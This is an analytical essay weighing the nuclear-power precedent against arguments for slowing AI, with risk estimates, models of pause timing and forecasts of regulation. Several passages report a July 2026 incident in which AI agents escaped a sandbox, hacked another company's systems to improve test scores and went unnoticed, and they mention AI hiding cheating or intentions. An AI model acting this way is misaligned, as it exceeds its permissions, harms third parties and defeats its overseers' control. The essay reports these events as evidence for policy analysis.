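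Safety advocates can answer that a meltdown has physical limits. A reactor can't explode like a nuclear bomb, and its core can't release more radioactive material than it contains. The link to weapons is harder to dismiss, but inspectors can monitor it, and a country usually needs years to turn a civilian programme into a bomb. Nobody has found a comparable limit on what an AI system could do. Still, the objection shows that sincerely believing a technology threatens civilisation isn't enough to justify stopping it. The route from the technology to the disaster has to be plausible in detail, which is again a question about e.

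Kelly's rule also assumes a long series of bets, whereas people may build the first superintelligence only once. A gambler playing a single round might reasonably choose the bet with the highest average payoff. But a civilisation that destroys itself loses all its later bets, including those on ordinary medicine and energy, so the series matters even if this bet is never repeated.

The casino example fits AI less well in two other respects. The gambler knows her odds exactly, whereas nobody knows the odds for AI. She can also choose to stake half her money, but nobody can risk half of humanity's survival. The closest equivalent to a smaller bet is probably to build somewhat stronger systems in stages and check each one before going on. Alexander sensibly says that he takes more from the example than the exact mathematics, but this means that nobody can use the argument to work out how slowly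 to go.

Finally, holding AI back may leave people exposed to other dangers. Persuasion argues that a system that could design a deadly virus could also design a universal vaccine, and that AI might help with asteroids, runaway climate change or the collapse of supply chains. This argument is about survival, not the medicines and income people would lose while they waited. Alexander partly agrees, since he expects that without AI humanity would eventually die of something else, perhaps in a century or two.

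*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports rough estimates from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems predict various disasters. The estimates are an 8.5 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and a less than 5 percent chance that AI will kill about a billion people by then. Other causes would account for between 3.5 and 8.5 percent over 24 years, or about 0.15 to 0.35 percent a year.

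If advanced AI removed all of those other dangers as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a ten-year pause would add roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points of risk. Alexander's lower estimate of the danger from AI is 20 percent, and someone who shares it should accept the added risk if the pause would cut that danger by a fifth, to 16 percent. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent should reject the pause, because it could reduce the danger by at most 1 point. The comparison is only approximate, because the forecasts concern disasters that kill about a tenth of humanity and Alexander's estimate concerns extinction.

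### Decades of accidents against a few months of incidents

Engineers have operated hundreds of reactors for decades, so they have a record of accidents to learn from. There have been no AI catastrophes, and people who study the subject disagree about whether the danger is serious.

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, restarted the argument in September 2026 when he supported a departing colleague's warning and gave his own estimate. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a somewhat higher range for Hinton.

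| Source of the estimate | Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | AI kills everyone (no date given) | 20 to 33 percent |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity (no date given) | 10 to 20 percent |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone within ten years | over 10 percent |
| AI forecasters in Tetlock's project | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | under 5 percent |
| AI forecasters in Tetlock's project | AI kills about a billion people by 2030 | under 0.5 percent |

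None of these figures resembles a reactor's failure rate. Tetlock usually tests forecasters by having them predict a measurable event with a deadline, then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford points out that waiting is an unsatisfactory way to test forecasts of human extinction. The project therefore also collects forecasts of smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, which people can observe and which may reveal something about the larger risks. Nobody can yet know how accurate its predictions for 2050 are.

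Some critics think journalists and politicians trust the AI industry's warnings far too readily. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that warnings of doom flatter the people who give them. These critics may be partly right. People who already fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a poll of safety researchers would overstate how worried the average expert is.

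Some of the warnings come from people who used to be less worried. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, also warned that people might lose control of a system that improves itself. Reactor manufacturers in the 1970s did not tell the public that their product might kill everyone. The AI researchers may still be wrong, but this difference makes their warnings harder to dismiss as the fears of outsiders who don't understand the technology.

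The disagreement is itself a reason for some caution. Someone who gives Alexander's 20 percent estimate only a one in ten chance of being correct, and otherwise assumes the risk is zero, should put the overall risk at 2 percent, which is already Aaronson's limit. But anyone can raise the result of this calculation by naming a more frightening number, as an anti-nuclear campaigner could have done. The reasoning works only if some evidence justifies giving the pessimists a one in ten chance of being right.

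The most discussed evidence of this kind is an incident from July 2026. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and that OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies later signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

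Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, compared extinction by AI to the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He said that, unlike biological or nuclear war, it was a made-up risk that people have absorbed from films. Mounk objected that the agents had left their sandbox to look for answers to the problems in their test and had coordinated in real time, and that AI systems can often hide their cheating.

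The incident supports part of what Alexander feared in 2023, because the agents did something their developer never intended and the developer didn't notice. It doesn't support the rest of his story, in which an AI waits and plans to do as much damage as possible, because by Mounk's account these agents were acting to get a better score.

The probability e is the chance that people lose control of an AI system multiplied by the chance that this leads to ruin. The July incident is good evidence about the first chance but weak evidence about the second. Two people could agree that the chance of a serious loss of control is 50 percent and still reach very different values of e. If one puts the chance that it would lead to ruin at 1 percent, e is 0.5 percent. If the other puts it at 40 percent, e is 20 percent.

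The July 2026 incident was almost the reverse of Three Mile Island. At Three Mile Island, the operators lost control of something very dangerous, but almost no radiation reached the public. In July 2026, the agents got past the barriers around them, and the damage was small mainly because they were not yet capable of much worse, or had no reason to do it. Engineers made reactors safer by studying accidents that most people survived. If AI systems also have small failures before large ones, developers can learn from them in the same way, and the comparison with reactors becomes much better. Alexander worries, however, that a really dangerous system would hide its faults until it was too late.

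### Pinker and Alexander on superintelligence

The chance that a loss of control would lead to ruin depends largely on whether AI can become far more capable than people, and on what it would then do. In autumn 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about this. Pinker declined but replied in writing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

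Pinker's first argument is that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The writer Richard Hanania, who published an earlier email exchange with Pinker, has made a related argument about diminishing returns to intelligence.

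Alexander answered that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If models keep improving, he argued, they will eventually surpass people. He cited research showing that different mental abilities are correlated in humans, rats, primates and birds, and the same seems to be true of AI. By his account, a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that one general factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark.

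He also mocked the argument in a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. A cruise ship is bigger than any person, even though size isn't really one quantity, since some people are tall and thin and others are short and fat.

Alexander's case is stronger in this part of the exchange. He quoted Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve, and the models then improved. Pinker now admits that he underestimated them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report. But Alexander's argument shows only that AI will probably become more intelligent than people, which is less than he needs. He concedes that progress will level off eventually and says only that nobody has a good reason to expect this just below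 the human level. It could still level off before AI can defeat everybody. Pinker's remark about experiments also matters, because an AI that had to test a new weapon in the real world would need time and equipment, and people might notice.

Pinker's other main point is that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. A system can be very good at solving problems without wanting power. Alexander could reply that a system can do harm without wanting power for its own sake, since the agents in July broke into another company's computers while pursuing a test score. This shows that harmful behaviour can come from an ordinary goal, but it falls far short of showing that such behaviour would extend to killing everyone.

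In November Pinker published a long rejoinder that opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write in 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and convinces people that it is safe. It then decides that humans are in its way, releases a dozen biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker noted drily that 2027 was only about six weeks away, which is a little unfair because the killing in the story happens in mid-2030.

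Pinker is right that a vivid story is not evidence. Each added detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as written. Reactor engineers write accident scenarios too, but they can attach measured failure rates to the pumps and valves. *AI 2027* had no such rates for an AI that lies. But ridiculing one scenario doesn't refute the general claim that a much more capable AI might be dangerous in a way nobody has described.

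Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how much AI will depend on people. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker sees AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as protection against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. This protection works as long as people run the factories and power stations, but it may not last, because companies have strong commercial reasons to automate both.

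According to Robbins, Pinker also dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". That is a fair criticism of a number nobody can derive, but it applies equally to Kaplan's comparison with aliens. A government deciding whether to restrict AI acts on some estimate of the danger, even if it refuses to write one down.

Pinker and Alexander disagree less about what to do than the insults suggest. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Pinker's position gives little support to accelerationists who use the nuclear precedent against every restriction, because he thinks dangers well short of extinction are enough to justify rules for AI. The case for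 slowing AI down, however, depends on the risk of extinction.

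## What would be lost if AI were slowed?

Not building reactors did harm mainly because utilities burned coal instead. AI has no equally clear counterpart to coal. The most likely loss from slowing AI is that people would keep dying of diseases that more capable AI might have helped to cure. Those deaths could far outnumber the deaths caused by not building reactors. But extinction would be so much worse that even a small reduction in its probability could justify a short delay.

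### The safe stasis fallacy

The writer Louis Anslow calls it a fallacy to treat technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Manheim (2024) agrees and says some effective altruists make this mistake by assuming that society will stay as it is if technology does. Both writers use the anti-nuclear movement as an example. Holding reactors back meant burning more coal because the growing economy still needed electricity, although the campaigners never asked for coal.

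David Manheim thinks halting AI would also leave many problems in place. People would keep using today's models to spread disinformation, and companies would keep finding new ways to automate jobs with them. He doubts that even undoing five years of progress would relieve the pressure on artists, writers and middle-class workers. Society would also lose the productivity gains that might have paid for a basic income.

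His conclusion is much weaker than Andreessen's. He calls the choice a "risk-risk tradeoff" and says that standing still isn't necessarily more dangerous than going on. His argument is compatible with speeding AI up, developing protective technologies first, or shutting AI development down entirely. On LessWrong, a reader of *Safe Stasis Fallacy* worried that without friendly AI people would be left with tyrannical human governments. The reply was that undirected progress wouldn't solve everything, even though stasis isn't safe by default.

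Others who work on AI policy also take the complaint about stasis seriously. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows the contrast between dynamism and stasis from a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel and recommends it as a clearer way to criticise controversial safety proposals.

One commenter who had worked in regulation in both industries told Manheim that nuclear power was a poor comparison for AI, and that anti-nuclear pressure had helped make reactors so safe. Manheim replied that he wasn't comparing safety in the two fields, only pointing out the same error in both. The nuclear history therefore shows that a halt can do harm, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm a halt in AI would do.

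### What would take AI's place?

For most work, the substitute for AI is a person or an older model. Another of Manheim's readers pointed out that reactors were supposed to replace a harmful source of energy, whereas AI art doesn't replace harmful artists. A company that can't buy a better model may pay more or get less done, but this doesn't expose anyone to soot, as burning coal does. The comparison with coal is stronger where people die because human effort falls short.

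The clearest loss would be in medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at about 170,000 a day. A slowdown would let some of these causes persist for longer, whereas a new coal plant adds another cause. That difference hardly matters to a patient who misses a cure by a year. However, researchers can estimate how many people a coal plant kills, but nobody can say which of the 170,000 AI would save. The loss also depends on what governments restrict, because a pause on frontier models might not cover specialised drug-design tools.

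Slowing AI might also leave people exposed to other catastrophes for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other existential risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. Scott Alexander once put the chance that a world without AI would end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50 percent. This can't be compared with his 20 percent estimate for AI destroying the world, because it includes decline like Venezuela's, from which a country can recover. But Alexander also thought that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the other risks.

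The closest parallel to coal replacing nuclear power would be less careful AI developers replacing more careful ones. Nick Bostrom warns that a pause could drive research underground or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could also move research into the military. In these cases the slowdown would increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. This would be much less likely if the pause covered every leading developer.

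The harms of AI systems already in use are a weaker argument against a halt, because they would continue with or without one. A halt would make things worse only if better AI would have fixed these problems, for example by catching disinformation, but better AI could just as easily produce more of it.

### America after new reactor projects nearly stopped

In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger draws a more reassuring lesson from the history of nuclear power. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that America would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The Atomic Energy Commission had recently expected reactors to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, so the listener might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, nuclear power's share levelled off at about 20 percent and the economy kept growing.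 Heninger admits that his description of the gap is not quite fair, because he counts from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another. In between, utilities also finished many reactors that they had already begun.

Heninger thinks that if the world stops short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, a dull future is more likely than a disaster. In that future, regulation stifles one field and the rest of society carries on. Heninger was responding to people who expect worse. Sam Altman had said that people would either make AGI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett feared that only a global government or a worldwide police state could enforce a long ban.

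He lists other technologies that existing institutions have held back. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. Innovation did not simply move elsewhere. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the West still having the best medical research. The Soviet Union is a counterexample, since it kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them.

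Heninger also disputes that other dangers justify rushing AI. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century: about one in 30 for biological threats and one in a million for asteroids. Someone who accepts Ord's figure for biological threats and Alexander's 20 percent for AI shouldn't rush AI to protect people from pandemics.

This answers predictions of ruin well, but it is a poor response to the charge that slowing AI would do harm. A country can avoid catastrophe and still have many people die, as many Americans did from the smoke of power plants that ran in place of reactors. Heninger concedes that nuclear regulation probably slowed economic growth. America also got by partly because it had coal and gas to burn.

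AI may also matter far more than one source of energy. A reactor makes the same electricity as a coal plant, but an AI that could do research would speed up medicine, energy and many other fields at once. Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* describes how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. If Amodei is right, a year's delay would hold back ten years of ordinary progress. Most of today's adults would not live to see the end of a fifty-year halt.

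Heninger replies that policymakers know only that someone is telling them this, and that other technologies came with similar hype. He compares people in the San Francisco Bay Area to people in Detroit in 1950, who would have underestimated every new technology except cars. He also notes that the information sector makes up only 5.5 percent of the American economy. But that figure measures today's industry, so it is weak evidence about a system that could do the work of scientists. Comparisons with other industries that regulators stifled are also inconclusive, because none of those industries could have done research for all the others.

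### A break-even calculation

It is possible to work out roughly how much safety a delay would have to buy. Suppose that only people now alive count and that every death is equally bad. Let

- T be the length of the delay in years,
- D be the number of people who die each year, about 60 million,
- f be the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, and
- N be the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion.

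The delay costs T × f × D lives. Cutting the chance of extinction saves, on average, N lives multiplied by the size of the cut. The delay is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

T × f × D / N

The table gives the required cut in percentage points.

| Length of delay | AI prevents 1% of deaths | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
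| 10 years | 0.07 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 45 years | 0.3 | 3.3 | 16 | 33 |

The critics are right that the loss could be enormous. If AI would prevent only 1 percent of deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 600,000 deaths, more than a reasonable estimate of how many people died over 30 years because America didn't build more reactors. If AI would prevent 10 percent, the same delay would lead to 6 million deaths. Even then, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.07 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,400, to save as many lives in expectation as it lost.

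Long delays are much harder to justify. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths, and it would have to cut the risk from AI by 3.7 percentage points to make up for them. Someone who puts the total risk at 2 percent must reject such a delay. If the risk is 20 percent, as Alexander estimates, a ten-year delay would have to remove a little under a fifth of it, and a 45-year delay would have to remove most of it. The possibility that a short pause turns into a long one is therefore a serious objection, even for people who are very worried about AI.

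Nobody has a good estimate of f. Slow clinical trials don't necessarily make it smaller, because if a cure needs ten years of trials, discovering it a year later usually means that patients get it a year later. But if patients are waiting because hospitals lack money or regulators have a backlog, slowing AI by a year may delay their treatment by less than a year. An estimate of f should also exclude deaths that human researchers would have prevented anyway.

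### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out everyone who might be born later. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits for most of them. Anyone who gives future people much weight will therefore accept longer delays for smaller cuts in risk. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view.

Counting deaths also treats an 85-year-old and a child alike. If each death that AI prevents gives someone ten more years, while extinction takes an average of 40 years from each person, the required cut falls to a quarter of the figure in the table. If AI could end ageing, the figures stay roughly the same, because people who die waiting and people who die in a catastrophe would both lose centuries of life.

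Effects on quality of life are mostly a reason not to delay AI. AI might relieve chronic pain or poverty without saving any lives, and the formula leaves out that benefit. It also leaves out any harm short of extinction that a slower transition might avoid, such as sudden mass unemployment.

Most importantly, the formula doesn't show whether a delay reduces the risk at all. Safety researchers might use the extra time well, or they might make little progress until they have the more capable system to study. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could increase the danger. It might come too early and use up people's willingness to pause again. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Rules might add paperwork without reducing the real risk, as critics of nuclear regulation say happened with reactors. If any of these effects outweighed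 the benefit of extra safety research, even a delay that deprived nobody of a cure would be a mistake.

An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the safety gained by waiting against the other dangers people face in the meantime. In the model, waiting makes sense as long as safety improves faster than those dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would gamble even more.

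### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom himself accepts much larger gambles in his 2026 paper. This surprised many readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had helped make AI risk a serious subject. He now compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. As in the break-even formula, he considers only people alive today.

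In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to about 33 percent.

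Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, people should launch at once. For some typical values, the formula gives the following.

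| Risk at the start | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | launch at once | launch at once | wait 7 months |
| 20 percent | launch at once | wait 3.2 years | wait 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | wait 8.8 years | wait 7.3 years | wait 3.9 years |

The waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. In the bottom left case, people would launch with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone. When Bostrom assumes that people care less about the distant future, discounting it by 3 percent a year, the wait in that case grows from about nine years to fifteen. He also finds that waiting is less attractive if the quality of life after the launch would be much better.

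He favours moving quickly until developers have a system capable of AGI, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because developers can then test the real thing and use it to help with the research. Progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months and would later slow down.

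This plan only partly satisfies accelerationists, because it calls for restraint just when a company would be most eager to sell its product. It also gives little support to a ban on training frontier models today. But the plan assumes developers can contain a dangerous system while they study it, and OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July 2026. It also depends on the leading developer having time to spare, and Bostrom admits any lead is now only a few months.

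### Objections to Bostrom's model

The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means about 205 million people, or 2.5 percent, die each year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.76 percent. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, but the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year.

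This error greatly changes the result. For a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of zero, but using today's real death rate raises it to about ten years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still well above zero.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who considers Bostrom one of the greatest influences on his views about AI, thinks it reckless to publish *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an analysis based on the interests of people now alive and leave future generations for later. Bostrom writes in a preface to the forum version that he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but that this work "might never get done". The paper also says that its results don't imply any particular policy. But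 a politician who reads only the abstract will find the claim that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences the model assumes. He guesses that an average person, offered a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse, would think the question was mad. He has no survey to prove it, but many people care about their grandchildren's future or the survival of humanity, and the model gives those wishes little or no weight. Bostrom briefly considers people's concern for their relatives and argues that its effects roughly cancel out, because old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people would hurry for their grandparents' sake.

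Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That is a powerful objection to a company that would take the risk on everyone's behalf. Supporters of rapid development could answer that dying patients haven't consented to a delay either. But most people would demand much stronger consent for exposing healthy people to a new danger than for failing to develop a cure in time.

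Bostrom's case for hurrying also weakens if medicine improves without superintelligence. He imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they now face over ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away, but gives no probability for it. Specialised medical AI might help bring it about, so a policy that slowed frontier models but not medical research would lose much less than one that slowed both.

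## Which regulatory outcomes does the nuclear precedent predict, and have they come about?

A short delay to AI would be worthwhile if it made AI a little safer, but a delay of several decades would have to remove most of the danger. A government's ability to reverse a slowdown is therefore very important. The nuclear precedent suggests it might not be able to, because American reactor rules accumulated for decades and Germany never lifted a halt it had announced as temporary.

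Very little of what the nuclear precedent predicts has happened to AI so far. No government has imposed a pause, and legislators have weakened or postponed several of the strictest AI rules. But it is too early to call the predictions wrong, because they cover decades and American politics shifted sharply in November 2026.

### Barnett's forecast

The most specific forecast is Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which he wrote for an online debate about pausing AI. He put the chance that society will impose an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. By this he meant legal restrictions that

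- keep advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years longer than if governments had left the industry alone, and
- have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not last forever.

He defined advanced AI as a system that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, so the forecast doesn't cover a six-month pause, a law with an expiry date, or a rule that keeps one chatbot off the market. The forecast is also very hard to check, because a ten-year delay would take at least ten years to observe, and even then someone would have to estimate when advanced AI would have arrived without the restrictions.

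Barnett described three ways in which an indefinite pause could come about.

1. Governments ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
2. They impose a temporary pause and later extend it, as Germany did with its reactors in 2011.
3. They write rules so strict that they amount to a ban. His example is nuclear power in the United States, where companies may legally build reactors but total capacity has hardly changed since 1990.

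Members of Congress have at least proposed the first two routes. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development, according to *AI moratorium*, an index of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Germany is the best example of the second route. Days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government suspended its recent decision to let reactors run longer and ordered the oldest ones offline for three months. Before the three months ended, the cabinet decided to close every reactor in the country. None of the eight that were offline restarted, and the last three reactors shut down in April 2023.

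But Merkel had reversed an earlier government's phase-out only the previous autumn, so the halt returned Germany to a policy that many voters had wanted all along. The German case is weaker evidence about a country where most people expect a halt to be temporary.

Barnett mentions other moratoriums that ended, such as the 1974 voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed. Barnett counts it among those that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, but governments negotiated that treaty after the collapse. A pause on AI could collapse in the same way if one country thought another was getting ahead.

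The third route depends on how much of the nuclear stall one blames on regulation. Weak demand and a shortage of capital also held reactors back. AI companies in 2026 have plenty of customers and investors, so regulation alone would have to cause much more of any similar stall in AI.

### Would a temporary pause end?

Barnett expects a temporary pause to be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many safety advocates worry that an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Barnett doubts that companies legally required to rule this out could do so within decades, let alone six months, without a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work internally.

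This problem is worse for AI than it was for reactors, because the nuclear regulator could work from measured failure rates and decide what level of risk to accept. But it arises only if a law requires proof before the pause can end. If the pause expired on a set date unless legislators renewed it, a deadlock would end it rather than prolong it.

Barnett gave two more reasons. One is the "compute overhang", the sudden jump in AI that could follow a pause because chips keep improving during it. The overhang grows with time, so the longer a pause lasted, the more nervous a government might become about lifting it. The other reason is that other groups might take over the cause. Someone who fears losing a job to AI has no reason to want the pause lifted just because safety researchers are satisfied.

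Even a moderate chance of extension greatly changes the expected cost of a short pause. Suppose that a six-month pause has a 75 percent chance of ending on time and a 25 percent chance of lasting ten years. Its expected length is then

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 10 ≈ 2.9 years

which is nearly six times as long as planned. If AI would prevent 10 percent of all deaths, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives as it cost, compared with 0.04 points for a pause that was sure to end after six months. Someone who fears a 20 percent chance of extinction could easily accept that, but someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent could not.

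In the comments, one person argued to Barnett that AI development would move to the countries with the loosest rules, and that other governments would then have to lift their pause to stay competitive. Barnett replied that he had never called an extension "very likely", only somewhat plausible. Another commenter said research could continue during a moratorium, and experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned to make them safe. But a supporter in the same exchange wanted restrictions to remain "forever" on any system that was not rigorously provably safe, which is close to what Barnett was warning about.

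David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium that would lead to permanent regulation, became "mostly convinced" that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, according to Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023). He still did not believe that a policy would remain in place indefinitely once people agreed that it was irrelevant. The history of reactor rules gives some reason to doubt this, because people seldom agree that a rule is irrelevant. For decades, some experts have called the rule on minimising radiation doses wasteful, while others still defend it.

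### Could governments enforce a long pause?

Barnett's argument about enforcement suggests instead that a pause would be very hard to sustain. He noted that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens although most would benefit from doing so, and a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more than a tax haven does. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years. If an international ban made computing ten times as expensive, progress at that rate would cancel the increase in about seven to ten years.

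Better algorithms would shorten this time further. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, they would cancel a tenfold price increase in about two years.

Progress in chips and progress in algorithms probably would not both continue under a ban. One reader pointed out that a ban would remove much of the profit that pays for better chips. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts expects progress in algorithms to slow dramatically too, as money and talented people move to other industries.

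Barnett concluded that only a worldwide police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades. In the comments on her *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global moratorium worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2 percent. She thought such a moratorium would probably never happen.

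Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly. In his view, global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply, as with climate treaties, and voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. He used an online forecasting tool, which put the arrival of transformative AI in 2040, and even drastic limits on computing delayed it only to 2070. But he was not entirely reassured, because he thought people a century ago would have been just as surprised to learn that California could effectively ban new housing without a police state.

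Heninger similarly thinks that ordinary regulators could hold AI back for about 50 years, as they did with reactors. The global pauses in his historical examples have lasted roughly that long. A commenter under the LessWrong version of his essay objected that a 50-year ban might be a dystopia too. The disagreement is mostly about how long a pause would last. A pause of a decade or two would meet Barnett's definition without a police state, but a pause of several centuries has no precedent.

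### Four more predictions

The nuclear history also supports predictions that don't require anyone to impose a pause.

- **Requirements only grow.** This is the regulatory ratchet, in which officials add rules and rarely remove them.
- **Rules protect established companies and designs.** A newcomer with an unfamiliar design has to pay for a longer review. Heninger notes that countries building reactors today still use types that engineers developed before 1970.
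- **One country's rules affect others.** American reactor rules applied only in America, but Heninger thinks that they held back nuclear research around the world.
- **An accident causes a crackdown.** After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year.

Many people who favour AI regulation take these predictions seriously. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, says that calls to prevent speculative AI risks look a lot like earlier calls to over-regulate nuclear energy, at least "if you squint". Alexander expects that AI regulators with the NRC's track record would slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it, but that the AI would be safe. The NRC's actual record is both less safe and less obstructive than he suggests. The core at Three Mile Island melted four years after the NRC began work, and utilities finished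 dozens of reactors under its supervision.

The table compares the five predictions with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Prediction | Evidence from AI | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary halt becomes indefinite | No government has imposed one; OpenAI ended a two-week pause of its own | Untested |
| Requirements only grow | California, New York, Colorado and the EU weakened or delayed strict rules, but states keep passing new ones | Mostly wrong |
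| Rules protect established companies | Several laws and bills cover only the largest developers | Wrong so far |
| One country's rules spread abroad | American states copy one another; the EU has postponed parts of its own law | Little sign of it |
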